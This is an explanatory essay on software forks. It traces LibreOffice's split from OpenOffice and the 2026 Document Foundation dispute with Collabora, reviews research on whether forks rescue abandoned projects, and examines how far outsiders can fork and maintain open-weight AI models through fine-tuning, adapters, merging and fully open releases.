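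Replies to LibreOffice on the social network Mastodon show how weak the fork's name is compared with OpenOffice's. One person wrote that everyone understands "OpenOffice", while "LibreOffice" sounds like software for running a library. Another asked LibreOffice's account for good alternatives to OpenOffice, and someone had to point out that the question was addressed to LibreOffice itself.

No Linux distribution could move Windows and Mac users to LibreOffice, so only the owner of the OpenOffice name was in a good position to redirect them. In 2016, Linux Magazine raised the possibility that Apache would retire the suite and give the trademark to The Document Foundation. Apache kept both, so anyone who wanted to work on the project still could, but people who knew only the old name went on installing the less secure program.

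### The Document Foundation removes Collabora's people

The Document Foundation, the German non-profit behind LibreOffice, owns the suite's name and decides how to spend donations. Anyone can offer code, and people who have contributed for more than three months can apply for membership, which they must renew each year. Only members can elect the board.

Collabora entered the project in 2013, when it took over SUSE's LibreOffice business and team. It sells supported versions of the suite, including one that runs in a web browser, and employs Michael Meeks, who had led Novell's work on OpenOffice.org. In spring 2026 the foundation ended the membership of about thirty Collabora employees and contractors. Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers*, published on 1 April, states that the company employs seven of the ten most prolific programmers in the history of the code, excluding release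 engineers.

*Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. The foundation says that earlier boards broke the rules for non-profits by awarding paid development work to companies whose representatives sat on the board, and by letting companies use the LibreOffice trademark for free when selling the suite in Apple's and Microsoft's app stores. It says audits in 2023 and 2024 found that it could lose its non-profit status as a result.

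In January 2026 the board adopted a rule requiring members to resign if their employer is involved in a legal claim with the foundation. Anyone removed under the rule must wait at least three years to reapply. Lawyers for the foundation and Collabora were discussing the old decisions, but there was no lawsuit. Italo Vignoli, one of the fork's founders and now its spokesman in the dispute, called the removals "a necessary evil". He said people had previously made decisions in their employers' interest, and that a third audit had gone well partly because of the foundation's new measures.

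Collabora replies that the former board members acted in good faith on the legal advice they had. It adds that the foundation itself asked the company to sign the trademark licence, and that Collabora voluntarily donated more than 15% of its app-store income. Thorsten Behrens, a former board member whose own company had received such a licence, says the board stopped the arrangement in 2022, as soon as it learned of the possible problem. Meeks wrote in 2023 that Collabora had bid for about 24 of the foundation's contracts and won about seven, worth a small percentage of either organisation's income. No Collabora employee had sat on the board for over two years.

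Collabora's supporters suspect other motives. The board's term had run out in February 2026 and the election was overdue. The removals took votes away from people likely to oppose the board, and Behrens called the removals a "power-grab". The foundation had also revived a browser version of LibreOffice that it had frozen in 2022 and that would compete with Collabora's main product.

The foundation's worry about its non-profit status seems genuine. According to an email quoted in its forum, the 2023 audit found €20,599.62 of misused funds and a risk to that status. Meeks says the latest audit confirms no misuse. The foundation won't publish the audits or name the auditors, so outsiders can't check these claims.

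The case for removing everyone is much weaker. The rule took the vote from dozens of people, although the disputed decisions involved only a few of their colleagues, who were former board members. The foundation already had a narrower remedy. In 2024 it had refused to seat Cor Nouws, a former board member from Collabora, on its membership committee because of a conflict of interest, even though he had received enough votes. Brockmeier likewise sees legitimate problems but doubts that the foundation needed to go so far.

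### LibreOffice after the removals

In the twelve months before April 2026, 47 people from Collabora wrote 43% of LibreOffice's patches, and eight programmers on the foundation's staff wrote 37%. Losing Collabora's work would therefore have badly hurt the project. The company announced that it would stop investing heavily in LibreOffice and contribute only where that made sense. It planned a smaller, simpler Collabora Office without Java or a database, and its own server for reviewing code. It also promised years of continued support for its existing product, which still uses the full code.

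The foundation published new figures in October, covering the year to 30 September 2026. They come from Vignoli (2026), in *State of the Project*.

| Group | Developers | Commits | Published share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 228 | 2,596 | 22% |
| Foundation staff | 11 | 4,818 | 41% |
| Seven companies | 58 | 4,636 | 37% |
| Published total | 297 | 11,676 | |

The three groups' commits add up to 12,050, which is 374 more than the published total. The companies' number is probably the wrong one, because subtracting the other two groups' commits from the total leaves 4,262, which matches the companies' stated share of 37%.

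On that reading, seven companies together had a smaller share than Collabora alone had half a year earlier. About half of the period came before the removals, so the companies' share since April is probably even lower. The foundation's staff made up for the loss by writing about 700 more patches than in the period that ended in April, and LibreOffice's total did not fall. The foundation had prepared for a break by hiring programmers, and it could afford them. It received more than €1.97 million in donations in 2025 and spent about €500,000 on its employees and €590,000 on contractors.

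Collabora has only partly withdrawn from LibreOffice. McNamara is no longer a member of the foundation, but he wrote fixes for flaws that LibreOffice announced in mid-November. Collabora has a commercial reason to let him do this work, since its customers run much of the same code. That reason will weaken if those customers move to the simpler suite and its code diverges from LibreOffice's.

Although LibreOffice prevailed over OpenOffice, it has not grown steadily. It had slightly more developers in 2026 than in Corbet's 2015 count, but they made only about half as many commits. A mature program may need fewer changes, and the early years included a lot of cleanup.

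### Volunteers, paid developers and foundations

Volunteers make up 77% of LibreOffice's developers and averaged about eleven commits each in the latest year, compared with about 440 for each programmer on the foundation's staff. Commit counts leave out much of what volunteers do, such as translating, testing and answering questions. But fixing a security flaw takes someone who knows the code and can work on it promptly, and a second person to check the repair. OpenOffice has often lacked both. Its volunteers have not kept the software secure, though they have kept the project going for years, which is more than its critics expected.

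Paid developers can do this work as long as somebody has a reason to pay them. Four IBM employees made most of OpenOffice's commits in 2015, so the project had few other developers to carry on the work when IBM lost interest. LibreOffice was safer because it had several employers from the start. But it came to rely heavily on one of them, Collabora, and survived their break partly because the foundation had begun to employ programmers itself.

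The Apache Software Foundation gave OpenOffice a legal home, servers and a security team that counted its overdue repairs, but it does not pay people to write its projects' code. Its board could demand monthly reports but could not make volunteers fix anything. The Document Foundation uses donations to pay for repairs, so they depend less on whether a company finds them profitable. That also gives its board more money and power for people to fight over. LibreOffice's founders had left a project whose owner gave outside contributors too little say, and in 2026 Collabora complained that its developers were "back where we were fifteen years ago".

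## How often does a fork rescue an abandoned project?

About four in ten popular open-source projects that lose all their main developers find new ones, but the newcomers usually take over the original project rather than starting a fork. The large studies of forks don't measure how often forks rescue abandoned projects, and the success rates they report are too high because they miss most of the failures. LibreOffice isn't a clear example of a rescue either, because its founders left OpenOffice while Oracle was still paying programmers to work on it.

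### Projects that lose all their main developers

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues studied popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting source code. For each of six programming languages, they took the 500 projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They kept the 1,932 projects with suitable records. In each project, they identified a small group of people who were the main authors of at least half the files. This group was a single person in 57% of the projects.

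A project counted as abandoned if all its main developers had made their last commits at least a year before the project's latest commit. It counted as surviving if someone new later became one of its main developers. For example, the two main developers of Satis, a tool for PHP programmers, stopped in August and December 2015. By January 2017, another developer had done enough work to count as their successor.

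By this definition, developers had abandoned 315 of the projects (16%), and 128 of those (41%) survived. One new main developer was enough to revive 86% of the survivors. In 64% of the survivors, the successor arrived within a year, and the chances fell steadily after that. About half of the surviving projects owed their recovery entirely to people who had contributed before the main developers left.

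The figure of 41% may be too high, because the researchers excluded projects whose owners said they no longer maintained them. It may also be too low, because it ignores forks, so a project like OpenOffice.org, whose developers carried on elsewhere, would count as dead. Some of the missing developers may also have been taking a break. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who had left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

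Most of the survivors were also small. The median survivor had 54 files when its main developers left, compared with 85 for the projects that did not survive, and was about a year younger. One person working in their spare time can learn 54 files but could not take over an office suite.

### Why surveys of forks find so many successes

In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) found 220 forks mentioned on the English Wikipedia that had their own name, infrastructure and developers. They treated a project as discontinued if it had shown no activity since mid-2010, about a year before they looked. Both the original and the fork were still active in 95 cases, only the fork in 65, only the original in 30, and neither in 19. They concluded that forking ensures software survives.

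In 44 cases, people forked a project because it had stopped or seemed about to stop. According to the paper's tables, all 44 forks outlived the original. A 100% success rate is not believable, and it probably arises because Wikipedia's editors rarely write about forks that fail quickly.

Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, used a much broader source, the 47 million forks on GitHub in June 2019. Most of these were copies that someone had either made to propose a change or never touched again. The researchers wrote a program to pick out independent projects by signs such as a new name, outside contributors or at least a hundred commits of their own. It found 15,306, of which 1,052 had started from a project that was already inactive. Of those 1,052 forks, 632 (60%) stayed active for more than two quarters.

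This sample also favours success. A fork could qualify by being active for at least a year, and 11,268 of the 15,306 met that test. The program also dropped any fork with fewer than three stars, which would have removed many failed attempts. Half a year of activity is also a low standard for people who expect to use software for a decade.

| Study | Abandoned | Rescued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
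| Avelino and colleagues | All main developers inactive for a year | A new main developer joins the same project | 128 of 315 (41%) |
| Robles and González-Barahona | The original had stopped, or seemed about to | The fork outlives the original | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | The original was inactive when someone forked it | The fork is active for more than two quarters | 632 of 1,052 (60%) |

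The share of abandoned projects that a fork rescues depends on two things:

share rescued = share that someone seriously forks × share of those forks that last

Surveys of forks measure only how often a fork lasts once someone has started it. In an invented example, developers abandon 1,000 projects, other people seriously fork 50 of them, and 30 of the forks last. A survey of all 50 forks finds a success rate of 60%, and a survey of only the well-known forks may find 100%. But forks have rescued only 3% of the abandoned projects, and neither survey includes the 950 projects that nobody seriously forked.

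The same selection effect distorts explanations of why forks succeed. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had revived a project, and Zhou and colleagues mostly interviewed people whose forks were still active. Even if all of them mentioned friendly colleagues, that would be weak evidence that friendly colleagues help, because people whose attempts failed may have had them too.

### Forks that followed a change of licence

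Some companies develop an open-source program and earn money by selling services based on it. When larger cloud companies sell the same services, the developer may put new versions under a licence that restricts competitors. The last version under the old licence remains open source, so anyone can fork it. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to such licences since 2018. She found only five lasting forks, which followed licence changes by just three companies. She found none for MongoDB, a database that changed its licence in 2018.

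Foster studied three of the five in detail. OpenSearch is a fork of Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of data. OpenTofu is a fork of Terraform, which sets up cloud computing systems, and Valkey is a fork of the database Redis. The table shows the number of regular contributors to each project. For Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, a regular contributor is someone with at least ten commits in the period. For the others, the minimum is five.

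| | Elasticsearch → OpenSearch | Terraform → OpenTofu | Redis → Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular contributors from outside the company, year before the change | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Their share of commits | 1% | 1% | 54% |
| Time from new licence to fork | 68 days | 15 days | 8 days |
| Regular contributors to the fork | 9 in the first year | 31 in the first year | 29 in the first six months |
| People who had worked on the original | 9, including occasional contributors | none | 18 |

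Valkey, a fork of Redis, is the most like LibreOffice. Before Redis changed its license, outsiders made more than half of its commits, although the company's own staff added most of the lines of code. In the six months after the change, no outsider made even five commits to Redis. Most of Valkey's regular contributors had worked on Redis before, and employers such as Amazon, Huawei and Ericsson supported them.

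OpenTofu had no such experience to draw on. Companies that used Terraform assigned programmers to learn the code, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the lines added in the first year. Amazon did something similar with OpenSearch because it was already selling Elasticsearch. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the lines added in the fork's first year and 63% in the year to September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

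A large group of outside contributors helped forks start faster and spread the work across more employers, but companies with enough money at stake maintained forks without one. These cases are weaker evidence about abandoned projects, because Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis all kept developing the originals. Foster's data end in September 2024, when Valkey was six months old. They count commits and employers, so they don't show how many users switched or how quickly the forks fixed bugs.

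### Fixes that do not reach the other project

A fork can share faults with the original long after a split, as the two office suites did. The clearest measure of how many fixes carry over comes from Neovim, a fork of the text editor Vim. According to *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024), Neovim's developers adopted nearly 46% of Vim's patches and more than 76% of its security patches, though some of the rest may have concerned code that Neovim no longer had. The median security patch took 37 days to arrive, over a quarter took more than three months, and most arrived after the flaw was public.

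Neovim is an active project, and less active forks probably do worse. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) traced known security flaws through the recorded history of public code. It found 1.7 million forks whose latest version seemed to lack a fix that existed elsewhere. Many of these are probably copies that nobody uses, so the researchers narrowed the list to serious flaws in popular, recently active forks and checked 195 cases by hand. The fix was missing in 135 of them. One fork accounted for 100 of the 195 cases, but the fix was still missing in 60% of the cases that remained after excluding it and another unusual fork.

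The maintainers sent 13 replies to inquiries about the flaw, nine of which confirmed it. The team behind Sony's version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones repaired its copy within days, but most of the maintainers who replied said they lacked the people to repair theirs.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects. It reviewed 153 security fixes that looked useful to another project in the same family and found that 83 were missing from that project. In both studies, a program had flagged the cases as likely to be missing a fix. The results therefore show how often the flags were correct, and the overall share of missed fixes could be much lower.

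Zhu and colleagues also measured how much work forks offer back to the original. The median fork had submitted only about 7% of its commits, although maintainers accepted 90% of the proposals they received. Many of the other commits were adaptations that only the fork needed. Still, changes usually failed to reach the original because nobody offered them, and only 17% of the rejected proposals involved any technical concern.

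In the data of Zhou and colleagues, about 83% of the forks that began from an active project showed no exchange of commits with it, though their method misses some changes that developers copied by hand. Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) report in *MOVis* that an earlier tool found thousands of changes that one version of a program had and a related version lacked. Missing such a change doesn't always endanger users. In their example, LinkedIn's version of Apache Kafka still contained obsolete code that Kafka's developers had deleted.

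### Does the right to fork protect users?

Nyman and Lindman (2013), in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, call forking "the single greatest tool available for guaranteeing sustainability" in open source. By sustainability they mean that a program can keep serving its developers and users. Because outsiders can continue the program, its owner can't make it useless by ending support. Contributors who distrust the owner can start their own version, as MySQL's original developer did with MariaDB. This possibility gives the owner a reason to treat contributors well. *Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software* describes the option to fork as an "invisible hand" for the same reason.

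Other companies can also build a business on code that its owner abandons. Nokia gave up its phone operating system MeeGo in 2011, and the Finnish company Jolla used the code to launch Sailfish OS the next year. Few forks are rescues of this kind. Nyman and Lindman cite a study of almost 400 forks in which 7% revived an abandoned project. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the share that started from an inactive project is also 7%.

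Fork counts can't show how well the threat of a fork works, because no fork happens when the owner backs down. The threat does not always work. Before OpenTofu began, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported an appeal to HashiCorp to restore Terraform's old licence, but HashiCorp refused. Elastic added an open-source licence again in August 2024, more than three years after Amazon's fork, but Foster does not establish that the fork was the reason. The threat is weakest when a project has been abandoned, because an owner who has lost interest in it has little to fear from a fork.

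The argument that forks rescue abandoned software depends on "sufficient community interest", a condition that Nyman and Lindman state themselves. Avelino and colleagues found 187 popular projects that had not gained a new main developer, although anyone could have copied their code. One developer in their survey argued that losing the main developers hardly matters, because people who need an open-source program will contribute to it or maintain their own copy. Avelino and colleagues replied that taking over a project requires time, skill and knowledge of the subject, and that many projects never find anyone with all three.

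With that condition, the argument comes close to the claim that software survives if enough people are willing to maintain it. The right to fork doesn't guarantee survival, but it is still valuable because without it those people would need the owner's permission.

Even a successful fork protects only the users who move to it. Zhu and colleagues describe tokio-tar, a component that lets programs written in Rust unpack archive files. It was a fork, and many other programs depended on it when its maintainers quietly stopped work. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker run code through a malicious archive. Another fork, astral-tokio-tar, had a fix, but programs that used tokio-tar did not get it until their developers noticed the problem and switched.

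### Conditions to check for a model

Several conditions recur in the successful cases, and some match the five steps from OpenOffice.org to LibreOffice. Failed forks may have met some of these conditions too, so the conditions are more useful for ruling out a rescue than for predicting one. Anyone can check them for a particular AI model before its developer stops maintaining it.

1. Someone needs it enough to pay for repairs or make them. More than half of the new main developers who answered Avelino and colleagues' survey had been using the project themselves, and Amazon had customers to keep. For a model, look for companies that have built products on it and would find it cheaper to maintain than to replace.
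2. Outsiders already do the work, or an employer will pay them to learn it. For a model, look for a company that already retrains it for its own product, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.
3. The outsiders can take everything they need, as the founders of OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey did. For a model, list what the developer has published besides the weights, including any safety tests, and check that the licence lets outsiders distribute altered versions.
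4. They start soon. Most of the successors in Avelino and colleagues' study arrived within a year, and all three licence forks began within ten weeks. For a model, see whether an outside team has already released a correction without waiting for the developer.
5. Users learn about the successor or receive it automatically. A fifth of the new main developers who described barriers to Avelino and colleagues had trouble getting access to the original project's repository. For a model, find out who controls the download page, and whether that page and the hosting companies would direct people to a corrected version.

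## Can outsiders fork and develop a model when they have only its weights?

LibreOffice's founders took all of OpenOffice.org's source code with them, so they could change anything in the program that Oracle could. People who download an open-weight model can copy it, train it further and publish the result, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. This can improve the model considerably. But they can't rebuild it with different training data or a different design, and they have no dependable way to combine many people's improvements in one copy.

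### Why nobody edits weights by hand

The programmer who fixed the crash on the table with no columns could see what the faulty line was for, but nobody can tell what a weight does by looking at it. A weight might be −0.0137, one of millions of numbers in a matrix (a rectangular table). Changing it to −0.0140 might very slightly alter answers about chemistry, cooking and tax law. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a group of weights, but maintainers usually rely on fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour.

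Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that outsiders therefore lose the two main ways of contributing to open-source software. One is the pull request, a proposal to add a change to the original project. Intel and AMD write the parts of the Linux kernel that support their own chips and submit them, so everyone who uses Linux benefits. A model's developer who received altered weights couldn't tell what they would do by reading them. Chip makers also adapt open-weight models to their hardware, but they upload each adapted copy as a separate model.

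Apple built Darwin, the core of macOS, from older free operating systems because it had their source code. But even a brilliant engineer outside Meta couldn't have used Llama 2 to build the next best thing, Nobel and colleagues write. They argue that fine-tuning only adjusts what is already in a model, and that a real fork needs the training data.

The arguments that outsiders need more than the weights are more convincing for pull requests than for forks. Moonshot has all the data and code behind Kimi K3, yet it made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further instead of starting again. Outsiders can also start from K3's finished weights, so they are not at a complete disadvantage, though they lack Moonshot's data and its experience of what worked.

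The same example is relevant to a dispute about the term "open source". The Open Source Definition, a widely used standard for software licences, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Nobel and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 fails this test because Meta did not release the training data. But the weights seem to be the preferred form for making an improvement like K3.1 Pro, although they are not the preferred form for changing the model's basic design.

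### What the download leaves out

In *The Model You Cannot Fork*, Voss lists what a developer typically withholds: the training data, the training code, the human feedback that shaped how the model talks and what it refuses, and the record of tests it failed. The test record is easy to overlook, but a maintainer who has just fine-tuned a model needs to know whether she has damaged anything, and without the developer's tests she has to write her own.

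In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, published a separate definition for AI. It requires the weights and the code that trains and runs the model. Developers must also describe their training data so fully that an expert could make a closely similar model from the description. Even some willing developers would find this hard to meet, because they don't hold the rights to everything they trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers, including those who release open models, to publish a summary of their training content. Voss points out that a summary provides far less than anyone would need to reproduce a model.

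### The cost of training again

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic that training requires:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, typically a word or part of one. For each token, the program does about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

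Training a model with 70 billion weights from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹, which is 150,000 times fewer. The table also includes an intermediate option, continuing the basic training on a trillion new tokens. Its figures are based on a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

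| Work on a 70-billion-weight model | Tokens | Operations | Hours on one chip | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | about $60 |
| Continued basic training | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 290,000 | about $580,000 |
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | about $8.8 million |

Real projects cost more, because these figures cover a single run in which nothing goes wrong and leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Larger models also cost far more. Voss cites an estimate of about $190 million for the final training run of Google's Gemini Ultra, and a projection that the most expensive run would reach a billion dollars in early 2027.

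Rebuilding an old model gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a small laboratory trained a counterpart to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from 2024, for under $5,090. At that price, a university department could afford to replace Alibaba's model if it had a fault that couldn't be fixed.

Fine-tuning works well for changing how a model uses what it has already learned. It can teach the model a new format for calling tools, a house style for legal letters, or to refuse certain requests, though whether such safety repairs last is a separate question. It is less reliable for adding a lot of new knowledge. Someone who wants the model to know a new programming language thoroughly, or the events of the past two years, would do better to continue training it on a large amount of text, as Cursor did for code.

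Other changes require training from scratch. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to the mixture of training data, the training objective and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights. Suppose a maintainer learns that the original data included thousands of forged medical papers. She can fine-tune the model to contradict the forgeries she knows about. To be confident that none of them still influences the model, she would have to remove them from the data and train again, but she doesn't have the data.

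### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning needs few operations but a lot of memory. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, which hold the weight itself and several numbers used to calculate its next change. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, far more than any single chip has.

The gap between the memory needed to run a model and to fine-tune it is even wider for the largest models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta ran it on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Fine-tuning all of its weights in the usual way would take about 13 terabytes. But it needs fewer operations per token than the 70-billion-weight model in the table, because it uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token.

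A low-rank adapter avoids most of the extra memory. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers. In a matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, full fine-tuning can change all 67,108,864 numbers. An adapter of rank 16 instead builds the change from a tall matrix, 8,192 by 16, and a wide one, 16 by 8,192:

new matrix = original matrix + (tall matrix × wide matrix)

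The tall and wide matrices contain 131,072 numbers each, so training adjusts 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many as the original matrix contains. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized matrix that can be added to the original. Every row of the product is a mixture of the same sixteen patterns, which limits what the adapter can learn, but sixteen patterns per matrix are often enough for a new style or a specialist task.

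The computer still has to run the whole model on every training example, so an adapter saves only about a third of the operations. It saves much more memory and storage. Training an adapter for the 70-billion-weight model takes little more memory than the 140 gigabytes of the weights, and less if the maintainer quantises them first. The adapter for this matrix takes up half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for the matrix at 16 bits per number.

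Developers increasingly help outsiders with this sort of work. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning it and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) points outside developers to the same tools but doesn't offer them the training data.

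### Moving a fine-tune to a newer model

An adapter resembles a patch because both are small files that record a change to something larger. Go-oo's developers applied their patches to each new release from Sun. When Sun had changed the same code, a programmer could read both versions and adjust the patch to fit.

Nobody can adjust an adapter like that. Suppose it raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.60, and the same position in the developer's next model holds 0.20. Adding 0.10 gives 0.30, but that position may now do something quite different, so there is no reason to expect the same effect. If the new model's matrices have a different size, the adapter won't load. If the new model is only the old one with some further training, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an old adapter may still work in part, though its owner would have to test it. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* therefore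 goes too far when it says that an old adapter can't be applied directly to an updated model at all. Researchers are trying to transfer adapters between models without retraining them, but according to tianpan.co, companies in practice train again.

That leaves a company three options when a better model appears. It can repeat its fine-tuning on the new model, keep using the old one, or drop its changes and give the new model detailed instructions. The third option becomes more attractive over time. In a hypothetical example from tianpan.co, a fine-tune that added fifteen points of accuracy to last year's model might add only three to this year's, because the new model already does most of what the company wanted.

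Repeating a fine-tune can take little work if the company has kept its training examples, but many companies don't keep them, according to tianpan.co. It can also be a large job. Harvey trained Kimi K3 for about two months to make Tenet, and moving to another base model might take a similar effort. Of the roughly 1,400 respondents to the developer survey that Mozilla reports, 24% named ongoing maintenance and updates as a difficulty with open models, and 18% named fine-tuning or customising them.

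One clear advantage of holding open weights is that nobody can force the holder to switch models. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would close its fine-tuning service, and the models customers have already fine-tuned there will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep running them for as long as it has suitable hardware and a runtime that supports them.

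For outside maintainers, the examples used to fine-tune a model stay useful longer than the altered weights. A team that collects 5,000 dangerous requests and good answers to them can use them to fine-tune the next model, and so can anyone else if the team publishes the collection.

### Merging two people's changes

A software project can accept work from hundreds of people because most changes affect different parts of the code. If one programmer edits the spell-checker while another edits the page layout, Git, the most widely used version control system, combines their work automatically. If both edit the same line, Git reports a conflict, and somebody reads the two versions and decides what to keep. Changes to different lines can still break the program when combined, but a programmer can look for the cause in the code.

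People merge models by arithmetic. They subtract the original weights from each fine-tuned version and add the differences back to the original:

merged weight = original weight + (first version − original) + (second version − original)

Suppose one volunteer trains a model to write better Portuguese and another trains the same model to refuse a dangerous chemistry question. One weight starts at 0.50. The first volunteer's training raises it to 0.62, and the second's lowers it to 0.42. Adding both changes to the starting value gives a merged weight of 0.50 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.54. The merged weight keeps only a third of the increase from the Portuguese training, and it is higher than the starting value even though the chemistry training lowered it.

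One such clash hardly matters, but full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so two versions overlap almost everywhere and the clashes can add up. A merged model often does worse at each task than the model fine-tuned for that task, and the loss tends to grow as people merge more versions. Merging still works well enough to be popular, especially when the changes are small, and people can reduce the damage by scaling the changes down or leaving out the smallest ones.

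The arithmetic always produces a merged model, even when the refusal and the Portuguese conflict, and no program reports the conflict. This is a problem for maintenance because the volunteers find out only if they test the merged model on both. If the refusal has gone, they can't identify the weight that caused the loss.

Merging also requires models that started from the same weights. Two models that different developers trained from scratch may use the same position in a matrix for unrelated purposes, so adding one model's weight changes to the other would probably produce nonsense. Developers therefore can't transfer an improvement from Kimi to Qwen by adding the weight changes, even if the matrices are the same size. LibreOffice could still take code from Apache OpenOffice years after the two projects split, and only the licences stopped code from going the other way.

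### Attempts to build models as people build software

Colin Raffel, a computer scientist who helped develop several early language models, has argued for years that communities should build models the way they build software. In *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, Raffel and Kandpal observe that wealthy research groups decide by themselves how to train a model and never update it after releasing it. By contrast, contributors kept improving the programming language Python for decades after its first release. They made thousands of corrections and added support for most of the world's alphabets, which the first release couldn't handle.

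Raffel told Analytics India Magazine that well-funded experts can achieve a lot in private, but that a large community working in the open is more effective and fairer. The magazine also describes Petals, a project that lets people donate computing power for AI tasks. Petals helps with the shortage of hardware, but a community still needs a way to decide whose changes to accept.

*Git-Theta* (2023) addresses that part of the problem. Ordinary version control treats a file of weights as a single block, so changing one matrix means storing the entire file again. Git-Theta, an extension to Git, uses the file's internal structure to store a small update by itself, report which groups of weights differ between two versions, and merge versions automatically. In the paper's example, the developers adapted an existing model several times and kept a history of the changes.

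With such a history, a maintainer could undo last month's change if it turned out badly, or see whose fine-tune had altered a given matrix. But the differences between versions still appear as numbers. A LibreOffice reviewer can read a ten-line patch and object to it, while a reviewer of weights has to run tests and hope they cover whatever has gone wrong. Merging with Git-Theta also doesn't remove interference.

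The idea hasn't changed how the leading models get made. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all train their models internally and publish the finished files. Raffel's complaint that nobody updates a released model is less true than it was in 2023, since Moonshot now publishes improved versions of Kimi, but Moonshot makes those updates itself. The largest joint effort was probably BigScience, in which more than a thousand researchers worked on a model called BLOOM, released in 2022. That was a collaboration to train a model once, which is different from accepting ongoing outside changes after release.

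Outsiders mostly share work that people can read or test separately, such as runtimes, training datasets and benchmarks. A volunteer can correct a wrong answer in a dataset as easily as a line of code, but the correction reaches the model only when somebody with enough hardware trains the model on the corrected dataset.

### What a fully open model adds

A fully open model comes much closer to giving outsiders what LibreOffice's founders had. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models available. All three come with data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Pythia's developers also published the order in which they fed the data to the model, according to *Puro-2B*, and OLMo's released their training logs.

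Checkpoints can save a fork a lot of money. Suppose the forged medical papers all appeared in the last tenth of a 70-billion-weight model's training. A maintainer could take the checkpoint from just before that point, remove the papers from the training data and repeat only the final 1.5 trillion tokens. On the assumptions in the table above, this would cost about $880,000 instead of $8.8 million.

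Data and code are of little use without a licence that lets outsiders build on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places BLOOM a step below fully open models because its licence restricts what people may do with its weights, data and code, even though all three are public.

Recompiling LibreOffice's source code produces a program that does the same things. For a model, Lin and colleagues expect a repeated training run to produce different weights even with the same data, code and settings, because hardware and software vary and some calculations don't come out exactly the same each time. They count a reproduction as successful if the new model performs about as well. A company that relied on the old model would have to repeat its tests on the new one, and its existing adapters might not work.

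Most of the fully open models that outsiders could afford to rebuild are small. The fully open Instella models, for example, have 3 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost a thousand times as many. *Instella* (2025) reports that earlier fully open models of Instella's size lagged well behind the best open-weight models on tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. *Puro-2B* finds that several fully open models, including Instella, now match or beat some open-weight models of similar size on some of its tests.

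Lin and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only a handful of chips, and it competes with models that started from open weights. But it only sorts search results by relevance. They think it's unrealistic for a university group to compete with commercial laboratories across reasoning, coding and everything else. They also stress that publishing data and code doesn't give anyone the computing power or skill to use them.

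### Do weights alone lead to a dead end?

Lin and colleagues argue that an organisation that depends on another developer's weights may reach a "dead end" if the developer stops releasing new versions or releases them on worse terms. The organisation can keep using and training the version it has but can't redesign it, so further progress becomes difficult "without substantial effort".

This is right for a single model. Each round of further training starts from the original developer's choices about data and design, some of which will look poor in a few years. LibreOffice's programmers spent years cleaning up code they had inherited, but a model's maintainers can't go back and clean up its training.

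Outsiders may be able to keep improving a model for a long time, though. Cursor and Moonshot both got much better models by training existing ones further. Outsiders can also switch to any architecture through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. They only need to be able to run the old model. Meta made its own small model, Muse Glimmer, by distilling Muse Spark. Distillation passes on the old model's faults as well as its skills, unless someone filters the faults out.

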